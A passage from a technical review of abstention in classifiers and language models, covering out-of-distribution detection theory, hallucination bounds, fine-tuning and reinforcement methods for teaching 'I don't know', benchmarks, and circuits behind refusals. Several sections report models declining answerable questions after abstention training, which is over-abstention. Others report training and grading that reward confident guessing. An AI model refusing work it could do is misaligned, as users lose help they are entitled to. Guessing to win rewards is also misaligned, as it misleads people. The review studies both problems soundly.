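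R is hard to determine because developers rarely know what the outliers will look like. One version of the method replaces R with an existing novelty score and needs only familiar data. Another version uses unlabelled inputs collected after deployment, which include both familiar inputs and outliers. It trains an extra output to distinguish these unlabelled inputs from the training images, then corrects for the familiar inputs among them.

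Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rule with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. They scored each method by a weighted average of errors and accepted outliers over all abstention rates, so lower is better. With house numbers as outliers, softmax response scored 0.318, and the rule scored 0.223 and 0.204 with two novelty scores. With textures as outliers, softmax response scored 0.350, while the rule scored 0.241 with one novelty score and 0.461 with the other. So the combination can do worse than softmax response alone if the novelty score is poorly suited to the outliers. The version trained on deployment data often did best when the training and test outliers came from the same source, but often did worse than the versions without outlier data when the sources differed.

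### Why no detector works for every outlier source

Suppose a detector uses only the colour of a lesion. Half of the familiar lesions are pink and half are brown, and half of all new patients have an unfamiliar disease. At one clinic the unfamiliar lesions are all pink, and at another they are all brown. The table gives the number of mistakes per 100 patients, where a mistake means rejecting a familiar lesion or accepting an unfamiliar one.

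| Rule | Clinic with pink outliers | Clinic with brown outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 50 |
| Reject everything | 50 | 50 |
| Reject pink | 25 | 75 |
| Reject brown | 75 | 25 |

The best rule for each clinic makes 25 mistakes there, but every rule, including one that rejects at random, averages 50 across the two clinics. The familiar lesions are the same at both, so a million more of them would not help in choosing a rule. Outlier exposure can help because a few examples of the outliers would show which rule to use.

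Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, developed a general theory of when such detection can be learned. The algorithm trains only on familiar data and must work for every pairing of familiar and outlier sources in a given collection. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest its type of model can achieve, at a rate that holds for every pairing. If the collection includes all possible sources, detection is not learnable except for trivial types of model.

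The colour example fails because familiar and unfamiliar lesions overlap. Detection is easier without overlap, but it can still fail. If there are only 1,000 possible inputs and no overlap, a detector can memorise every input it sees in training and reject all the others. It never accepts an outlier, and after 100,000 training examples it rejects on average less than 0.4% of familiar inputs, however the familiar data are distributed. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, there are always gaps between the training examples. A gap may contain outliers or familiar inputs that the sample missed, and the detector cannot tell which from the training data.

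For standard fully connected networks and sources that do not overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but finiteness helps little in practice. The number of possible colour images at the 448 × 448 resolution that Roy and colleagues used has about 1.45 million digits, so no training set could come close to covering them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in a version of the finite case, detection is learnable only if the model can represent every way of accepting and rejecting inputs, except perhaps rejecting them all.

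Other restrictions can make detection learnable. One is to limit the possible familiar sources to a finite number, provided that, for each one, a single rule can perform close to the best possible with every outlier source that might accompany it. The two clinics do not meet this condition. Another is to limit how tightly inputs can cluster. If outliers can be at most ten times as dense in any region as they would be if spread evenly, a gap covering 0.1% of the possible inputs can hold at most 1% of the outliers. With this limit, the theory also requires a model that could in principle separate everything correctly.

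Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, instead relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of training data needed differ from case to case. This turns several of the negative results into positive ones, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. However, a developer who does not know the outlier source may also not know how much data is enough. The relaxed definition also does not help at the two clinics, where no amount of familiar data is enough.

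### Criticism of novelty scores

Li and colleagues argue that the common scores measure the wrong thing. A distance score measures whether an input has unusual features, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier can choose between known labels. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source. Their experiments on ImageNet show both kinds of failure:

- Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which lowers the classifier's confidence. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUC of only about 0.6.
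- With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence scores also accepted more than 60% of the outliers on average, over 14 models and several outlier sets.
- Keeping only the features most useful for catching a given outlier set raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But features chosen for one outlier set made detection worse on others, and choosing them takes examples of the outliers.

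More data on familiar classes may not help detect unfamiliar inputs. Some methods treat disagreement between several plausible models as a sign of novelty, but more familiar data makes the models agree, regardless of how many outliers there are. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that this kind of detector got worse as the training set grew.

Density models have a related problem. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact density of familiar inputs rejects values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Rejecting only high values gives 0.92, because almost all the outliers are on that side. The better detector depends on where the outliers are, so it can't be chosen from the density of familiar inputs alone.

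Faulty tests may explain part of the poor performance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the classifier's own training classes as an outlier. Correcting this raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, not a rebuttal. It also found a gap between detectors with and without access to outliers.

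The errors may also be less "irreducible" than Li and colleagues claim. They estimate the best possible result by training a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of outliers, but a more flexible classifier might separate them better. Even with the linear classifier, the error for the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, was only a little over 5% in AUC terms. Most of the remaining problem is choosing which features to use without examples of outliers. The dermatology study eased this problem by supplying examples from related diseases, but its best AUC was still only 0.830.

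A detector's performance also depends on how the developer trained the classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture and training data but different training methods. A network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detectors worked on it, and many detectors did worse when the training differed from the standard method. Detectors that used more of the network's internal features were less affected. A developer who retrains a classifier to make it more accurate therefore has to retest the detector, preferably on the kinds of outliers it is likely to encounter in use.

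## Training a language model to say it does not know

A novelty detector is little help with the question about the minor botanist's birthplace, but a language model could learn to reply "I don't know". Ordinary training produces little of this behaviour. Developers can teach it with new training examples or rewards, but the resulting models also tend to abstain on questions they could have answered.

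Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant with example conversations and rewards for good responses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages encourage hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

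### Why pretraining produces guesses

The argument about pretraining begins with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test set with equal numbers of each. They count a statement as valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then prove that:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

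The error rate is the share of false statements in the model's output, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the share of the training text those statements make up.

A language model makes few spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns it can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Its error rate at sorting right answers from wrong ones is then high, and a well-calibrated model must produce errors when it generates answers.

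A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. Suppose that 90% of the training examples about birthdays give a date and 10% say "I don't know". The model puts all its probability on a reply that makes up 10% of the examples, so its calibration error δ is 0.9 and the bound no longer requires any errors. Pretraining pushes a model away from always giving this reply, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities. As a result, pretraining also leads the model to give dates it does not know.

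### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many such errors to expect. Suppose a training set has ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two botanists. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, here 2 in 10, or 20%. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate as the probability that the next statement will be about someone not in the sample. The reasoning is that if many names have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet.

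A model could memorise the two botanists' birthdays. Its errors come from questions about people absent from its training data, and the singleton rate indicates how often such questions will arise.

For facts with no pattern, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. With s = 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least 15.3% for ten million examples and 18.9% for a billion. With 10,000 examples the third term is 0.90, so the bound is negative and rules out no error rate. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as roughly s, so for large training sets the bound is close to the best possible.

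*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier form of this result that did not cover questions or "I don't know" replies. The newer version still assumes error-free training text and facts that nobody could guess from other information. In practice, a botanist's name may hint at her birthplace, which would lower the error rate, while mistakes in the training text would raise it.

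The bound applies to models straight after pretraining. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but developers judge the results mainly with benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, guessing instead of abstaining can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though sometimes less than it would give an answer containing a hallucination.

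One proposed scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence level. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The rule is equivalent to Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 40, while model B guesses and gets four of them right.

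| Confidence level t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The same reversal occurs in real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

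Another experiment tested a simple fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful form of abstention, but not how much those scores have influenced developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy score was slightly lower than o4-mini's, so accuracy cannot be the company's only concern.

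### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, developed an early method for teaching abstention by example. They argued that ordinary fine-tuning encourages guessing because it trains the model to complete an answer to every question, including those whose answers it never learned in pretraining. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the pretrained model every question in a labelled training set.
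2. Put the questions it answers correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set.
3. Write out each question with its correct answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure. Add "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce these answers and expressions of certainty.
5. In use, let the model answer, add the same question about certainty and let it complete the reply.

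The uncertain examples keep their correct answers, so the model is trained on the missing fact together with the words "I am unsure." One variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. Another sorts the examples without labels by asking the model each question ten times and treating the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues ranked a model's answers by confidence, which combined the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure". They then scored the model by average precision, which is high when correct answers rank above wrong ones. A developer who set a cut-off on this confidence score would have an explicit rejector, even though the score comes from learned behaviour.

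The table shows average precision in per cent on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. ParaRel tests factual knowledge, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Test | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-7B | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-13B | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA-3B | 26.1 | 24.8 |
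| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 67.4 | 77.4 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six comparisons, with the largest gains for the largest model. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of five datasets, R-Tuning also did better on a sixth that the models had not seen. They concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that transfers across tasks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one new dataset and three models of at most 13 billion parameters, all from 2023.

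### Over-abstention after fine-tuning

Later versions of the method usually train the model to answer "I don't know" to every question it got wrong. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite experiments in which this made models abstain far too often. The share of questions answered correctly fell by more than a third on two datasets, from 45.1% to 28.6% on the quiz questions of TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, which come from search-engine users.

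Zhu and colleagues identify two causes of excessive abstention. One is that similar questions receive opposite labels. Suppose a model picks answers at random on 1,000 four-option questions. It gets about 250 right, and those questions keep their answers. The other 750 are labelled "I don't know", although the model was equally ignorant about all 1,000. Zhu and colleagues looked for such conflicts by comparing models' internal representations of the questions, and found that many questions labelled "I don't know" had a near neighbour that kept its answer. A model trained on such pairs may learn to abstain on both.

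The other cause is that the model changes during fine-tuning while the labels stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. Among MMLU questions for which the model had originally given the right answer a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. The model did not answer all of these correctly afterwards, but some questions labelled "I don't know" before fine-tuning may no longer deserve the label by the end.

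Their remedy, CRaFT, addresses both causes. It measures how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain its answers are, then measures both again after a short trial round of fine-tuning. CRaFT does not label a question "I don't know" if the model improved on it. Among the other questions the model got wrong, it gives that label to those with the least certain answers. Zhu and colleagues report that this reduces over-abstention and improves a score that combines reliability with helpfulness.

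Applying the "I don't know" label only to a model's least certain errors can miss errors about rare facts. If a model consistently gives the same wrong birthplace for a botanist, its answer looks certain, so the question may never receive the label. The training then helps least with confident errors, which a confidence threshold would also miss.

### The hallucination tax of reinforcement learning

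Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason. The model tries to solve a problem, a program checks its final answer, and training makes rewarded solutions more likely. If every problem has an answer and only correct answers are rewarded, the model never receives a reward for abstaining.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement finetuning to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They found that this could reduce abstention on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. On unanswerable word problems, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

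To counter this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by another model, o3-mini. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers starting with 1, and the solver must find that number from the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem can't be solved. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's changes and found about 87% of them sound. Training on some of the remaining 13% would therefore have rewarded the model for abstaining on problems it could solve.

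The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" in response to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. The table compares reinforcement learning without and with the unanswerable problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable word problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Correct on grade-school problems | Correct on competition problems |
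|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

The competition test has only 40 problems, so a drop of eight percentage points is about three problems, though the researchers averaged eight runs. Scores on the other mathematics tests fell by at most five points.

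The jump on factual questions is striking because the added training problems were all mathematical. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but their test does not establish this, because it contains 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, and no answerable factual questions. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%, so a result of 99% could reflect good judgement, severe over-abstention or a mix of both.

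The reward also gives the model no incentive to abstain on an answerable question that it finds hard. Suppose q is the probability that a question is unanswerable and p is the probability that the model's answer is right if the question has one. Answering has an expected reward of (1 − q) × p, and abstaining has an expected reward of q. The botanist certainly had a birthplace, so q is zero and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

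Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule would correct this if developers used it as a training reward. With t = 0.75, the model would lose 3 points for a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6, compared with 0 for abstaining. This would reward abstention on obscure facts as well as impossible questions. The model would still have to learn which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and if it overestimated its chance of error, it would again abstain too often.

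### Does the habit carry over to other questions?

*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) tests how far abstention spreads when a developer tells or trains a model to avoid a topic. Its benchmark, SELECT, arranges 394 harmless concepts in a hierarchy. If the target concept is "rivers", the model should also abstain on questions about the Nile, a narrower concept, but still answer questions about oceans, a sibling concept, and bodies of water, a broader one.

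The study compared five techniques on six models from 2024 and earlier. Activation steering changes a model's internal values while the model runs. Preference training gives the model pairs of replies and trains it to favour one reply in each pair. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate as a percentage.

| Technique | Target concept | Narrower concepts | Sibling and broader concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
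| Instruction in the prompt | 97.4 | 72.6 | 21.5 |
| Instruction with worked examples | 97.0 | 83.8 | 31.4 |
| Activation steering | 97.6 | 69.0 | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 82.2 | 76.3 | 30.4 |
| The same, then preference training | 70.2 | 67.4 | 24.5 |

With prompting and steering, models abstained on average 21 to 26 points less often on narrower concepts than on the target concept. With fine-tuning on example replies, the drop was only 7 points. The comparison favours fine-tuning, because its training data included questions about narrower concepts, while the plain instruction came with no examples. Fine-tuning was less precise on combined topics such as "books about people", where models abstained on more than half of the neighbouring questions they should have answered.

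Vasisht and colleagues found no considerable correlation between how often a concept appears in pretraining text and how often models abstain on it. This suggests that developers can make a model avoid a rare topic about as easily as a common one. The finding does not show that a model will detect gaps in its own knowledge, because the developers chose the topics to avoid.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of situations without restricting the topic. It combines 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others are unclear about what the user wants, concern events after the model's training or leave out necessary information. For example, one question about how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram omits the dog's weight. A smaller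 language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The 20 models were from 2024 and early 2025. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset with missing information. Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained correctly about as often as the version with 8 billion.

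Two comparisons isolated the effect of reasoning training by testing each reasoning model against the model it was built from. Correct abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on questions in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning models were specially trained in. Giving one of the models more reasoning steps improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one dataset. The written reasoning often included expressions of uncertainty that were missing from the final answer.

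Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, saved at successive stages of post-training. In most situations, abstention improved while the model learned from example replies and human preferences, then declined when it received rewards for verifiable answers. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' findings from their own training runs. On questions with missing information, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during training on example replies.

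None of the six situations in AbstentionBench involves a documented fact that the model failed to learn, so a high score would not show that a model abstains on the botanist's birthplace. *PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this by asking about concepts that do not exist. Many models abstained much more often on invented concepts than on common ones. But the three that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their success may come from a general reluctance to answer.

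There is less evidence on larger commercial models. The website Live in the Future reports another organisation's results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The model answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis. This was a record at the time, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly 90%. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 38% of all questions and abstained on about 5%. Newer models may behave differently.

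### Adjusting a learned habit

To adjust learned abstention, a developer has to change the training examples, the rewards or the prompt. The effect of these changes is harder to predict than the effect of moving a threshold.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples that most affect abstention in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. One example that scored as helpful was a reply declining to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. One that scored as harmful was a reply that confidently compared two pieces of music when the user had asked whether the model knew them.

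Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting the replies worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the replies in 2.5% of the training examples with abstentions, the retrained models abstained more often on unanswerable questions. When they rewrote the same share to encourage answering, the models abstained less. Both changes had larger effects than rewriting randomly chosen examples. But some of the gains faded as training continued, and the size of the effect varied between models. A developer can therefore change how often a model abstains with a small amount of data, but still has to retrain the model and measure the result.

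In reinforcement learning, the share of unanswerable problems in the training data roughly controls how often a model abstains. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shi and colleagues found that a 1% share had almost no effect, 10% raised abstention on unanswerable questions to about 80%, and 30% raised it to about 95%. A 50% share brought no further gain in abstention, and average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% when training included no unanswerable problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B changed little at 10% but abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions at 30%, so a share that works for one model may do almost nothing for another.

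Changing the prompt requires no training. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a general instruction describing when to abstain, and it increased correct abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without a large rise in unnecessary abstention. The effect of a prompt can vary widely between models. In tests by Vasisht and colleagues, a plain instruction to avoid a topic made Llama 3.1 8B abstain on 97% of questions about it, but Gemma-2 2B on only 25%.

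Kalai and colleagues suggest putting the scoring rule in the prompt, for example by telling the model that a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention loses none. This would let a user choose t for each question, much as an engineer adjusts a threshold. In their 2026 paper, they report that GPT-5-mini outscores o4-mini under such stated rules, although o4-mini has higher plain accuracy.

A stated rule for when to abstain can help only if the model can identify its doubtful answers and acts on that. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

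## What triggers abstention inside a language model

A language model might abstain because it lacks the fact a question asks for, or because of something that usually accompanies a missing fact, such as an unfamiliar name or a prompt hinting that the question has no answer. These explanations predict the same behaviour on most questions but can predict different behaviour on rare ones. Several groups have looked for the trigger by measuring and altering what happens inside models.

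A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with attention heads, which copy information between words, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one word at a time. Both add their output to a list of numbers for each word, called its activations. The last word's final activations determine the logits for the next word. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each part contributes to a reply such as "I don't know", then remove or strengthen that part and see whether the reply changes.

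### Familiar names and the default to decline

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In the paper's account, the model declines to answer by default, but answers when internal features that respond to familiar names suppress this tendency. By altering these features, the researchers could make the model decline or invent an answer.

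A familiar name suppresses the model's tendency to decline, regardless of which fact is requested. As an invented example, suppose the score for declining is 4 − 5f, where f is the name's familiarity from 0 to 1. The model declines if this score exceeds that of its best candidate answer.

| Question | f | Score for declining | Best answer's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of a minor botanist | 0.1 | 3.5 | 1 (a guess) | declines |
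| Einstein's birthplace | 1 | −1 | 6 (right) | answers correctly |
| Name of Einstein's first dentist | 1 | −1 | 1 (a guess) | answers wrongly |
| Birthplace of a minor botanist, learned in training | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3 (right) | declines needlessly |

The model has no more information about Einstein's dentist than about the botanist's birthplace, and its best guess has the same score in both cases. But Einstein's name switches off the tendency to decline, so the model gives its guess as the answer. An online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to keep the model from declining even when it lacks the fact.

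If this account is right, the risky questions are about rare facts attached to names that appear often in the training text. A botanist's name, for example, often follows the Latin names of the plants she described, so it could appear thousands of times while only one page gives her birthplace.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) reported similar signals in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features indicated whether the model recognised an athlete or a film. Altering them could make the model decline questions about people and things it knew, or invent details about ones it did not. These features were found in the base model but also affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training may therefore attach "I don't know" to an existing signal of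 recognition instead of teaching the model to check each fact.

A model can recognise a name without having the right fact about it. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai in Arabic, yet altering the recognition features still works.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps in Claude using a replacement model, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in a companion paper. The replacement model swaps Claude's multilayer perceptrons for more readable parts trained to imitate them, so a trace may differ from what Claude does. The experiments that changed Claude's replies are stronger evidence than the traces, but they cover only one model, which Anthropic released in late 2024.

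### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions had no definite answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed a document that the researchers had removed. They measured each model's inclination before it wrote anything:

margin = highest logit of any word that starts an answer − highest logit of any word that starts an abstention

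A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and the sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUC of 0.81, but 11% to 41% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model, still had a margin of zero or higher.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every attention head and multilayer perceptron:

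1. They trained the gates, leaving the model itself unchanged, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From that starting point, they trained the gates again with a pressure to close.
3. They repeated step 2 with a pressure to open instead.
4. They labelled a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open against the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed against the pressure to open.

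The labelled parts made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Removing the abstention-promoting parts switched more replies from abstaining to answering (17.1%) than the other way (7.8%), but lowered the AUC by only 0.03. Removing the commitment-promoting parts lowered the AUC by 0.17, compared with about 0.07 for removing the same number of random parts. Removing the commitment-promoting parts also made the models answer more often, even though they were labelled as promoting commitment.

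These results suggest that most of the information about answerability is in the parts that push towards answering, which push less when the answer is missing. The abstention-promoting parts act more like a general brake. In another test, the researchers strengthened each group of parts by a factor of up to three:

| Parts strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
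|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Strengthening the abstention-promoting parts had much the same effect as raising a confidence threshold, cutting false answers by about ten percentage points and increasing over-abstention by about as much. Even when the researchers multiplied these parts by 1,000, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. A small classifier given each part's contribution separately was 12.2 points more accurate than the sign of the margin, so the models do not use all the information they hold.

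Nguyen and colleagues found that the push towards answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, even on questions that the model then declined. They describe abstention as a late correction that is often too weak. This seems to contradict the account of Claude, in which declining comes first and recognition suppresses it. But the layer-by-layer measure counts only direct effects on the final logits. If an early layer suppressed declining in a later one, the measure would count that effect under the later layer. The models and questions also differ between the studies, so the order remains uncertain.

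Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Their circuit therefore shows how ten models respond when a passage lacks the answer, but it may not operate when a model never learned the fact in question, such as a botanist's birthplace.

### Directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. For each reason, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. In one pair, the first prompt asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the second asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist.

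An abstention direction is the average activation on the prompts that call for abstention minus the average on their partners, scaled to length 1. The researchers computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. During a reply they added the direction to the activations at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength m:

new activations = old activations + m × direction

The main tests used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and m = 16. In some middle layers, adding the direction for ambiguity or for missing knowledge made the model abstain more often on the matching kind of question. Random directions had no clear effect. In one case, the model had wrongly given 1940 as the date of a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant.

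The same additions also made the model decline more questions it should have answered. The directions can therefore control how often the model abstains but do not make it better at identifying which facts it lacks.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine was 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 for missing knowledge and harmful requests, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harmful requests. Random directions in this model have cosines of about ±0.02, so these overlaps are larger than chance but still small. Even with a cosine of 0.19, only 3.6% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

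Every missing-knowledge question uses an invented name, so the direction might represent an unfamiliar name rather than a missing fact. A fairer test would include questions about obscure facts involving familiar names, such as who set the type for the first edition of *Pride and Prejudice*. Itai and colleagues also used questions built in the same way to both compute and test their directions, so it is unclear whether the directions work on other kinds of question.

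### Refusals for knowledge and for safety

A model may respond "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" because it lacks information or because the request is harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one set, every prompt asks for a phone number. The knowledge prompt asks for the number of a character in a novel, and its answerable partner asks for the Library of Congress's. The safety prompt asks for a private resident's number, and its harmless partner asks for the building manager's.

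They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a version of each that they had fine-tuned for both kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between the knowledge and safety directions was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Two newer models gave 0.78 and 0.72. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the answerable prompts, with a strong effect in Llama and a weak one in Gemma.

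The overlap between safety and knowledge refusals was uneven. A classifier trained only on activations to tell safety refusals from their harmless counterparts was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds of refusal diverged in the last layers, where one favoured words such as "presently" and the other favoured words such as "legal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

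The cosines that Son and colleagues report are about four times the 0.19 that Itai and colleagues found in a similar comparison. Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of layer, because Son and colleagues report the layer with the greatest overlap, while Itai and colleagues used the layers where each direction had the most effect. The prompts may matter too. A model might decline to give a fictional character's phone number partly because phone numbers are private, which would make a knowledge refusal look like a safety refusal.

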